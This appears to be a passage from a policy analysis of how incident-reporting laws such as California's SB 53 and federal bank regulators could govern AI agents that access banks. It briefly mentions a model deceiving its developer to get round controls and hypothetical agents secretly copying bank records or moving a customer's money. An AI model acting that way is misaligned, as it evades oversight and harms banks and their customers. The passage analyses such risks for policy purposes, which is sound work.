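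In California, a company that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is also Arizona's usual maximum fine for a felony. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has to show that a reportable incident occurred and that the company did not report it properly, which is far simpler than proving that a manager recklessly let an agent into a bank.

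The main gap is in the definition of an incident. As enacted, SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe. An agent that secretly copied a Phoenix bank's records, or moved one customer's $5,000, would probably not be covered. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers more kinds of behaviour, but courts cannot enforce it. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers would be more useful to banks, particularly if the report itself could not be the basis for a charge.

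### Bank regulators

Federal bank regulators have strong powers, mostly over banks. Without a criminal trial, they can fine a bank or order it to stop an unsafe practice. In 2023 guidance, they told banks to check an outside supplier's security before signing a contract and to monitor it afterwards. Regulators can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and those companies must promptly warn their bank customers about an incident that seriously disrupts the service for four hours or more.

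These powers could reach a developer that runs an internal agent for a bank. They are of little direct use against a developer whose agent logs in with a customer's password, because that developer is not working for the bank. Regulators could instead tell banks which agents to admit and on what conditions, such as requiring each agent to identify itself and use a token with limited permissions. Developers would then know the rules before their agents logged in. For everyday bill payments, this is better than having a jury decide afterwards whether a payment was a crime.
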